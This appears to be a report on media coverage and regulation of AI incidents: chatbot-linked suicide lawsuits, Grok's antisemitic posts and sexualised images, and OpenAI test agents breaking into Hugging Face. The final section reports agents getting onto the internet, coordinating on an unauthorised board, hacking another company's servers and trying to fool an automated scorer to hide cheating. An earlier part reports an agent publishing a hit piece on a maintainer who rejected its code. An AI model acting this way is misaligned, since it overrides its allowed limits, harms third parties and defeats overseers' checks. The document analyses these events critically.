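California's law is easier to connect with the Setzer case. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and seven months before the Raines did, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to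 a machine. They must also take steps to keep the bot from producing sexually explicit images for those users. People harmed by a violation can sue. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

The companies moved at about the same pace. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025 and began work on estimating users' ages. On 29 October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, thirteen months after Garcia sued. This meant giving up part of its business, a bigger change than the warning message Chai had added after the Belgian death.

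### Settlements and state suits

In an important ruling on 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of them. According to Moen, Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product under liability law, but only for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it. The ruling did not decide whether any of Garcia's allegations were true.

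The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026. Moen reports that the terms are not on the docket and that several other families settled with the same defendants. Garcia dropped the suit for good on 15 October, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", a phrase that leaves unclear how much the suits contributed. The company said it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

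The cases against OpenAI are still open. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raines' suit is one of the twelve. Lawyers have since filed more cases.

States then followed the families in suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Unlike the families, a state making this accusation doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix also note that the suits closely resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media, which the states had just settled. Attorneys general had legal arguments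 ready and could fit chatbots into a story they had already told about technology companies and children.

By 25 October 2026, Moen had found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### How many people heard of the cases

No known poll asked people whether they had heard of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine or the Belgian man. Pew found in early 2025 that about four in five US adults had heard at least a little about ChatGPT. That figure is an even looser upper limit on awareness of the Raine case than the Bing Chat figure was for Sydney, because almost everyone who knew of ChatGPT by then had encountered it through something other than the case.

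### What the coverage can and cannot show

A few painful cases can mislead readers about how common such deaths are. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. At that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have discussed their feelings with it, and some of their families would find the conversations. The existence of such cases is therefore weak evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

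On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million users. The total sounds more alarming than the share, but neither shows whether chatbots cause suicidal thinking, because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. OpenAI also warned that the estimate may change because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. A better test would compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, but nobody seems to have published one for suicide.

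Cause is just as hard to establish in a single case. The Belgian widow had taken her husband to an emergency department a year before he found Eliza, and the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to treat him. She is convinced that he would have lived without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who occasionally saw him agrees, but neither can know. Rottenberg's parents had found her a therapist and doctors for her physical health problems. According to the logs described by MPR News (2026), she mostly used ChatGPT for tasks such as finding recipes and writing cover letters, though she had also instructed it to act as her therapist. Suicide usually has several causes, and under reporting guidelines journalists should not present it as the result of one.

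Complaints make this worse, because the plaintiffs choose which excerpts to include. OpenAI argued in November 2025 that the Raines' lawyers had quoted Adam's chats selectively. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Google likewise said that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A trial would test such claims against the full logs, but Garcia's case ended before trial. The filings made these stories safe to report, but so far readers have only allegations and denials.

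However, some independent evidence supports the families' claims. Reporters at Vice and De Standaard tested the technology behind Eliza and found that it could encourage suicide, so the Belgian family's account did not depend on one unusual conversation. The weakness OpenAI admitted in long conversations would matter most to people who confide in a chatbot for hours. The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages for self-harm increasingly often but never ended the conversation. If true, this would be a serious failure even if ChatGPT was only one of several influences on him.

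The coverage was therefore better evidence of faulty safeguards than of a rising number of deaths. Most of the official measures fit this narrower claim. SB 243's procedure for suicidal users makes sense even if chatbots do not increase suicide overall, because a company that can detect a person in danger should respond well. The case for excluding all minors from open-ended chat depends more on how often harm occurs and how many teenagers the chatbots help, and a few lawsuits are not enough evidence to establish either.

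| | Belgian man | Sewell Setzer | Adam Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported first | La Libre, from his widow's account and chat logs, on 28 March 2023 | The New York Times, on 23 October 2024, on his mother's lawsuit | The New York Times and NBC News, on 26 August 2025, on his parents' lawsuit |
| Days until general news carried it | None; a general newspaper broke the story | One after the filing; nearly eight months after his death | None after the filing; more than four months after his death |
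| What carried it there | An AI expert who put the family in touch with the newspaper | A federal complaint with chat logs, and a prepared press launch | A state complaint with chat logs, and a prepared press launch |
| Share of the public known to have heard of it | No known poll | No known poll | No known poll |
| What officials did | A state secretary promised action; no known result | Senate testimony in September 2025; SB 243 in October 2025 | FTC orders and Senate testimony in September 2025; suits by nine states over ChatGPT in 2026 |

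## Grok's public posts and images, 2025 to 2026

The conversations in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI stayed on private devices for months before anyone reported them. But Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gives many of its answers in public, because anyone on Musk's social network X can tag @grok in a post and the reply appears on the site.

Three sets of Grok's replies became international news. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, in July it praised Hitler, and around the new year it posted huge numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. News organisations covered the first two episodes within hours. Only the images led regulators in London and Brussels to open formal investigations.

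### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

On 14 May 2025, users who asked Grok about baseball, animals or taxes got replies about violence against white South African farmers. Musk and President Donald Trump had both promoted the baseless claim that these farmers face genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok answered a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, then added a monologue on farm attacks. The off-topic replies continued for a few hours.

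The cause was a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's question. xAI said someone had altered the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political topic. According to The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies*, Grok had been contradicting Musk by telling users that there was no such genocide, and an employee instructed it to change its answer. The new instruction then affected replies on unrelated subjects.

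Samaa TV's *Grok chatbot updated after white genocide comments* reported that users posted screenshots the same day. The story reached a general newspaper, The Guardian, on that first day. Czopek (2025), *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists reports from that Wednesday by The Guardian and Rolling Stone among its sources.

Reporters also used an unusual source, the chatbot itself. When Nolan and Smith (2025) asked Grok for an explanation on Thursday morning, it gave the answer quoted in their headline, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. The answer was roughly right, but a chatbot can produce a convincing account of its own behaviour even when it has no information about the cause.

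That night xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying the change had circumvented its code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock. In February, after users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI engineer had similarly blamed an employee for the change.

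### The posts of 8 July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company added instructions to the bot's published prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to Czopek, The Verge reported the change on 7 July.

The worst posts came on Tuesday. Grok misidentified an unrelated woman in a photo as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in Texas floods, and added a remark about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century leader could best deal with such people, it chose Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a video game villain, and wrote a detailed rape fantasy about Will Stancil, a liberal commentator.

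The New York Times, CBS News and Rolling Stone covered the posts that day. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) appeared at 9:08 pm New York time, about two hours after Grok's account announced the removals. The technology press had reported the likely cause first, as The Verge wrote about the new prompt a day before most people had reason to care about it.

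Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) was among the reports that recalled Tay. Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, was also similar to Microsoft's. xAI later took more of the blame. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said an update at 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

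That account fits Tuesday's posts, because the update's 16 hours would have ended at 6 pm in New York, around when Grok's account first called the posts an error. But the Forward reports that on Sunday, a day before the update, Grok was already blaming "Jewish executives" for forced diversity and writing that they dominated Hollywood. The weekend's new prompt, or something older in the model, must also have contributed.

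Grok had three scandals in five months, and later reports sometimes confused them. Euronews (2025) listed Grok's statements questioning the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust among Tuesday's posts, but Czopek dates them to mid-May.

### The images

On 29 December 2025, X offered its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, an article from The Independent on Newswav. Users could produce the images without any unauthorised change. They asked Grok to undress people, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

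It is unclear which outlet reported this first. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child abuse images, was an early authoritative source. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) cites the foundation's statement that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children.

X began by warning users in early January that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a BBC report reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office replied that this merely made unlawful images "a premium service", as quoted in The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake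 nudes*. X added technical restrictions on 14 January, 16 days after the launch.

Outside groups had begun counting the images by then. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 tweets from 25 December to 1 January. It found that in 53% of the images of people, the subjects wore very little. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The article was in the record of a US House committee by 4 February.

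The most quoted number came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them showing children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* says the group analysed 20,000 images with the help of AI and scaled up the result to 4.6 million images. Each image in the sample therefore represented about 230, so the figure for children must rest on roughly 100 images. Chance alone could shift that figure by about a fifth in either direction, and mistakes in judging age could add further error.

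Even the low end of the estimate would be appalling, but people stated the number with more certainty as they repeated it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording turns an estimate into a minimum. It also equates sexualised images of children with illegal material, which is a narrower category.

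### What changes when a chatbot answers in public

Grok's replies appeared under its own account on X, where many reporters and politicians already spent time, so nobody had to leak them. Screenshots could still circulate after X deleted a post. By contrast, reporters could not confirm that the replies in Deepa Gupta's forum post about Sydney were real.

Politicians could see Grok's output without waiting for a newspaper to report it. Quartz's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok is under fire after insulting Polish politicians* reports that in July Grok insulted several of them, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. On Wednesday 9 July, the day after the worst posts, the digital minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said on the radio that Poland wanted an investigation. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that he wrote to the European Commission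 the same day. The usual path from disclosure to officials took about a day for Grok, with several steps happening at once.

Outsiders can also measure a failure when the output is public. Two nonprofits and a newspaper could count Grok's images without xAI's help, whereas the share of ChatGPT users who discuss suicide is known only from OpenAI's own estimate. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in images after X restricted the feature. Images made in the app are much harder to count because only the person who requested them sees them.

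In Britain, publication affected which images the regulator could investigate. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the act covers chatbot output that people share with other users. The act mostly excludes images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over the images on Grok's public account, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone app.

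### How governments reacted

| Date | Who acted | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Turkey | Insults to the president, the republic's founder and religious values | A court blocked about 50 posts |
| 9 July 2025 | Poland | Antisemitic posts | Asked the European Commission to investigate |
| 15 July 2025 | European Commission | Antisemitic posts | Called xAI to a meeting |
| Early January 2026 | India | Images | Ordered X to stop Grok from generating obscene content |
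| 10 and 11 January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Images | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| 12 January 2026 | United Kingdom | Images | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 26 January 2026 | European Commission | Images | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 2 December 2026 | European Union | AI tools that undress people | A ban took effect |

Turkey's block, often cited as the first time any country censored Grok, had little to do with Grok's posts about Hitler. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* says that prosecutors relied on laws against insulting state figures and religious beliefs, which carry prison sentences of up to four years. The order was not a full ban and covered some 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). A later order covered Grok's whole account on X,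 but Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that the account was still accessible in Turkey.

The European Commission responded cautiously to Grok's hate speech. Two days after the July posts, it said it was in touch with X, and it met xAI the following week. Swindle (2025), in *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, notes that the US military signed a deal with the company at about the same time. In November, the Commission was still only in touch with X, though a spokesman called Grok's output "appalling" (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*).

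The response to the images was much quicker. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January, demanded an explanation by Friday and opened an investigation the next Monday. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the weekend before the investigation opened, and *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) describes these as the first national bans on access to it. The European Commission had meanwhile told X to keep all its documents on the chatbot, according to *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery* (Storyboard18). The Commission is also investigating whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the site, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services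 Act* (European Commission, 2026).

Neither investigation has reached a decision. In October, Ofcom narrowed the British case to illegal content and made no findings on the duties it dropped (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok still made sexualised images of people who users said had not consented. The investigations opened within weeks, but eleven months later they had led to changes at X and no known penalty.

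The new European ban applies to the AI systems that make such images, whereas both investigations concern X's duties as a platform. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish politician Michael McNamara for the ban and leaves out Grok, so the scandal may have helped the ban along without being its origin. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. X had filed three annual risk reports under the existing law, and none mentioned Grok as a risk.

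### Why the images drew more action than the hate speech

The images hurt identifiable people, many of them children, and this surely influenced officials. But the severity of harm alone is a poor predictor of what governments do, and other factors explain the difference better.

Existing laws already covered the images. In Britain, it is a crime to share intimate images without consent or to possess sexual images of children, whether or not a machine made them. Vergnolle calls child abuse material the category in which "illegality is least in doubt". The legality of offensive speech is much more contested and varies by country. Turkey acted fastest on Grok's words, but it also had criminal laws it could use. In the Lee Luda case, too, the fine was for privacy breaches rather than offensive remarks.

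How long each incident lasted probably mattered nearly as much. By the time the Polish minister wrote his letter, xAI had stopped the posts and was deleting them, so governments had little left to order, as with Tay. The image feature ran for 16 days, and X first responded by charging for it. Officials therefore had something to stop, and they looked weaker each day it continued.

Ofcom treated hate content and Grok's images differently, though both were on X and fell under the same law. In May 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, while it pursued the images through a formal investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The commitments cover user posts in general, so this is only weak evidence that regulators find hate speech easier to negotiate over than to punish.

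Some of the speed in January may have come from accumulated impatience, because the images followed two earlier scandals and months of polite contact between Brussels and X. If the images had come before the Hitler posts, the gap might have been smaller. The legal difference would have remained, though, and it seems the strongest of these explanations.

### Opinions of Grok and opinions of Musk

Musk was part of the Grok story, whereas Microsoft's chief executive had not been part of the Tay story. Musk had promised to rid the bot of "woke" ideas and had promoted the claim about South Africa himself. When Britain threatened to act, he said that its government wanted "any excuse for censorship". His admirers could see the investigations as an attack on free speech, while his critics could see Grok's posts as an expression of his own views.

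The best evidence on this is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). The polling firm asked 1,087 US adults open questions between 23 March and 3 April 2026, recorded their spoken answers and categorized them. It found that opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on how people already felt about Musk. This is believable, but the question was "What do you think about Elon Musk owning Grok?", wording that steers people towards talking about Musk.

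Respondents were then given a description of the images and asked how they felt about them. Outrage or disgust was the largest category, at 34%. Slingshot says this reaction "crossed normal dividing lines", which is another reason officials could act on the images with less political risk than on speech. But the question included stark figures, 1.8 million images of women and more than 23,000 of children, so the 34% measures reactions to that description, not how many people were already angry.

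Another 13% volunteered that they had not heard of the incident. Slingshot never asked respondents whether they had heard of it, so some of the other 87% may not have either. Someone who first learned of the images from the question could call them disgusting and be counted as outraged. One woman in Slingshot's published answers exclaimed over the 23,000 images of children, a number she had just been given. The 13% is therefore a minimum for the share who had not heard, give or take about two points of sampling error, and the true share could be several times higher. Slingshot could have measured this share by asking, before it described the incident, whether people had heard of it.

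Grok is unpopular in Britain. In July 2026 YouGov put its impression score, the balance of positive over negative opinions, at -22.4, against an average of -1.2 for AI companies. Grok also did worse on quality, value and whether people would recommend it. The data don't show why, but YouGov says the cause could be Musk, the controversies or both.

A single score can't separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of people's opinions of Musk, because he owned Grok before, during and after every incident, and no other chatbot had the same scandals under a less divisive owner. YouGov collects these ratings daily, so a better test would be whether Grok's score fell in the second week of July 2025 or in January 2026 while opinions of Musk stayed level. Even that would be imperfect, since people may think less of Musk because of what Grok posted.

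| | "White genocide" replies | Antisemitic posts | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported first | Users of X, on 14 May 2025 | Users of X, by 8 July 2025 | Unclear; users of X had been requesting the images since late December 2025 |
| Days until general news carried it | None | None after the main posts | No exact figure; Ofcom acted on reports within seven days of the feature's launch |
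| What carried it there | Public replies and screenshots | Public replies, screenshots and the name "MechaHitler" | Public images, victims' complaints and the Internet Watch Foundation |
| Share of the public known to have heard of it | No known poll | No known poll | No direct measure; at least about 13% of US adults had not |
| What officials did | No known action | Poland's request and a meeting with the European Commission; Turkey blocked other posts | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, an order in India, and British and EU investigations that remain open |

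## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Usually only their operators can see them fail, whereas anyone on X could read what Grok posted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and general news outlets covered it four days later as a cybersecurity story. The next day OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and news outlets around the world reported the story within hours.

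### Two smaller incidents earlier in the year

Early in 2026 an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected the code under a rule requiring a person to understand every change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the agent then published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and of discriminating against AI. It later posted an apology.

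Like Sydney's messages to Kevin Roose, the attack on Shambaugh had a named target who could write about it and text that anyone could quote. Shambaugh described it on his own website, and the technology sites The Decoder, Ars Technica and Tom's Hardware covered it. It is unclear how many general news outlets followed.

Ars Technica retracted its article in February because it contained fabricated quotations. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article said that an AI tool had made them up and that Ars Technica had attributed them to Shambaugh. Another reader, who had seen the retraction, accused Tom's Hardware of publishing fake news, although the agent's attack on Shambaugh was real. This is only one comment, but it shows that an error in an early report can make people doubt a true story.

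Even less is recorded about how widely news spread of an internal leak at Meta in March, which also involved an AI agent. Outsiders had no public post to read, and there is no known count of the coverage. The leak is easy to confuse with another story, in which an OpenClaw agent wiped a Meta AI executive's email inbox. Tom's Hardware says the inbox story went viral.

### From a security notice to the wire agencies

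From 10 to 13 July, agents that were supposed to stay offline during a test of their hacking skills got into Hugging Face's systems. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July. The company said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model had powered the system. It had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

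The earliest known press reports are from Monday 20 July. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) covered the notice for eSecurity Planet, a trade site. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) brought it to a more general audience the same day. Specialist sites may have published something over the weekend, but the technology press led by at most four days.

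Axios called the attack one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. It also gave a good deal of space to Hugging Face's complaint that the safety rules of leading commercial models had blocked its investigators from analysing the attack. The investigators instead used a Chinese model that they could run themselves. Readers of Axios on Monday would have learned that defenders needed better tools, but would have had no reason to connect the attack with OpenAI.

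On Tuesday 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". The Jamaica Gleaner ran the Associated Press' *AI system hacks into another AI company on its own* (2026) the same day, and the Nashua Telegraph, a New Hampshire newspaper, ran the Associated Press' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) on Wednesday.

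The word "rogue" had reached headlines by Wednesday, when The Philadelphia Inquirer ran *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* followed on Thursday and opens with the same sentences, so both outlets were probably using Associated Press copy. The Wall Street Journal called the break-in "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Another AP story that Thursday, *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026), began by comparing the event to science fiction.

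The break-in had been public knowledge since 16 July, and OpenAI's announcement added little about the damage. As with Deepa Gupta's forum post about Sydney, a known event became much bigger news when people learned something new about it, in this case that the agents were OpenAI's. Part of the reason was OpenAI's fame. The announcement also changed how people understood the break-in, because readers of the first notice would naturally have imagined criminals behind the agents, and there were none. Both explanations probably mattered, though they are hard to separate.

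### How much the companies shaped the first reports

OpenAI's announcement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" and included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that the PR spin was "a little too clean" and that both companies looked great. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted her and found that national media had mostly adopted the companies' framing. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told the site that such framing works because journalists on a deadline have to work fast. Dandurand and colleagues gave much the same explanation for Canadian reporters' enthusiasm about AI.

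The companies' version was soon challenged. By Thursday, NPR was quoting Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who said that talk of an AI acting on its own eased some of the pressure on OpenAI. Vicsek and colleagues had found that articles citing only people with a stake in a product were the most favourable to it. In this case, reporters were also quoting people without a stake within two days.

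Hugging Face promotes open models, which anyone can download and run, and the break-in gave it a good argument for them. NPR quoted Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying that defenders needed wide access to tools nearly as strong as the attacker's. The following Monday, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. The industry debated open models vigorously, but the debate hardly appeared in the headlines about rogue AI.

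### What the August reports corrected

OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the analysis in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and notes that neither group took payment from OpenAI.

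These reports settle most of the conflicts over dates. Straight Arrow had dated the hack to the weekend before OpenAI's admission, which is a week too late. Reuters, as quoted by Platformer, reported that an agent began to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, shared Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread through its systems on 12 July. Some agents had been finding ways onto the internet since May.

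The reported number of attackers changed the most. Early reports described "an AI agent" or "two AI models", but one model can run as hundreds of agents at once, each with its own task. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no count but said METR's was accurate. The newspaper says the attack lasted six days, which fits the time the message board was active from 8 July better than the length of the break-in.

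About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had just released. Most of the rest came from a research model that the company never planned to sell.

The first reports also gave an incomplete account of the agents' motive. OpenAI said in July that the models were after the solutions to their test, and Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared them on NPR to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. But within about four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it, so that it wouldn't detect the cheating. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade, so they gained nothing. Some agents were still after solutions, as OpenAI had said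 in July.

These corrections came 36 days after OpenAI's admission and made the break-in look worse, with hundreds of attackers and a large effort to hide the cheating. Earlier corrections to the story of Facebook's negotiating bots had made that event seem less serious and less interesting. Forlini (2026) explained the new motive to Fortune's readers in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. There is no way to tell how many people who had read about the stolen answer key in July saw the correction.

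### "Gone rogue" or badly supervised

OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain the word "rogue", although headlines said the company had blamed its models for "going rogue". In the statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and made them the subject of nearly every verb. It also admitted that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off. Reporters could have written a story about negligence from the same statement, and Cools read it that way, telling NPR that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards".

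Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made the most sweeping version of this criticism. She said the incident was about OpenAI sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that "could have perfectly prevented" it. In her view, talk of autonomy and intent benefits OpenAI by helping it avoid responsibility while making its products seem unstoppable.

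The computer scientist and author Cal Newport made a similar case in late July, telling his readers that "AIs aren't going rogue." He argued that the test was meant to see whether AI systems could get around restrictions and break into servers, so nobody should have been surprised when they did. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and cited a Financial Times report that the company had received warnings of a possible hacking incident and that its staff were "unsurprised".

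Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, thought many critics were using such arguments to avoid the subject. He agreed that laboratories are responsible for what their models do, but argued that they also don't fully control the models, and that the attack demonstrated both. OpenAI had left its agents unattended for days, and they had broken into another company because training had taught them to go to great lengths to reach a goal.

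Newton was mostly answering people on the social network Bluesky, some of whom called the affair a marketing stunt. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins had made a milder version of that complaint to Straight Arrow, calling the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI may well have chosen wording that made its models sound impressive, but the affair looked much less like a stunt by late August, when OpenAI reported that it had paused some training and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

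The August findings give considerable support to the charge of negligence. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team blocked one of their routes and rebuilt the service. But the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Three days later, it discovered that its agents were the intruders.

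Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures. OpenAI worded its admission in two ways, and the difference might matter in court. The technical report, as Forlini quotes it, says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the blog post says they "should have".

Nearly all this evidence comes from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question of safeguards. A company's admissions against its own interest are fairly trustworthy, but more caution is warranted for flattering claims such as OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the setup it uses for ChatGPT. Khlaaf's "perfectly" also overstates the evidence. An alert helps only if someone understands it, and the responders on 5 July had not understood what they saw. The agents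 also used several previously unknown flaws.

The findings fit Newport's account less well. He described a program that carried out one model's odd plan, but hundreds of agents with separate tasks had found each other, divided up the work and persuaded each other to continue. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Others read the message board, called the hacking unethical and refused to join. The test was not meant to measure this behavior, and "no 'rogue' agent" does not describe it well.

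The word "rogue" is accurate in the sense that nobody directed the attack, but it is misleading if readers imagine a machine with a grudge or a plan to escape. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. OpenAI had also accidentally encouraged cheating by rewarding some earlier instances of it in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the technical report, reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

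Newton therefore has the stronger argument. The less predictable an agent is, the more careless it is to leave it unwatched with its safeguards off, so evidence that the models were out of control strengthens the case against OpenAI, provided that the company knew or should have known of the risk. Khlaaf is still right that the choice of words matters, because it affects what readers think needs fixing. "Rogue AI" suggests that the solution is an off switch, while "negligence" suggests rules for how companies run their tests and penalties for breaking them.

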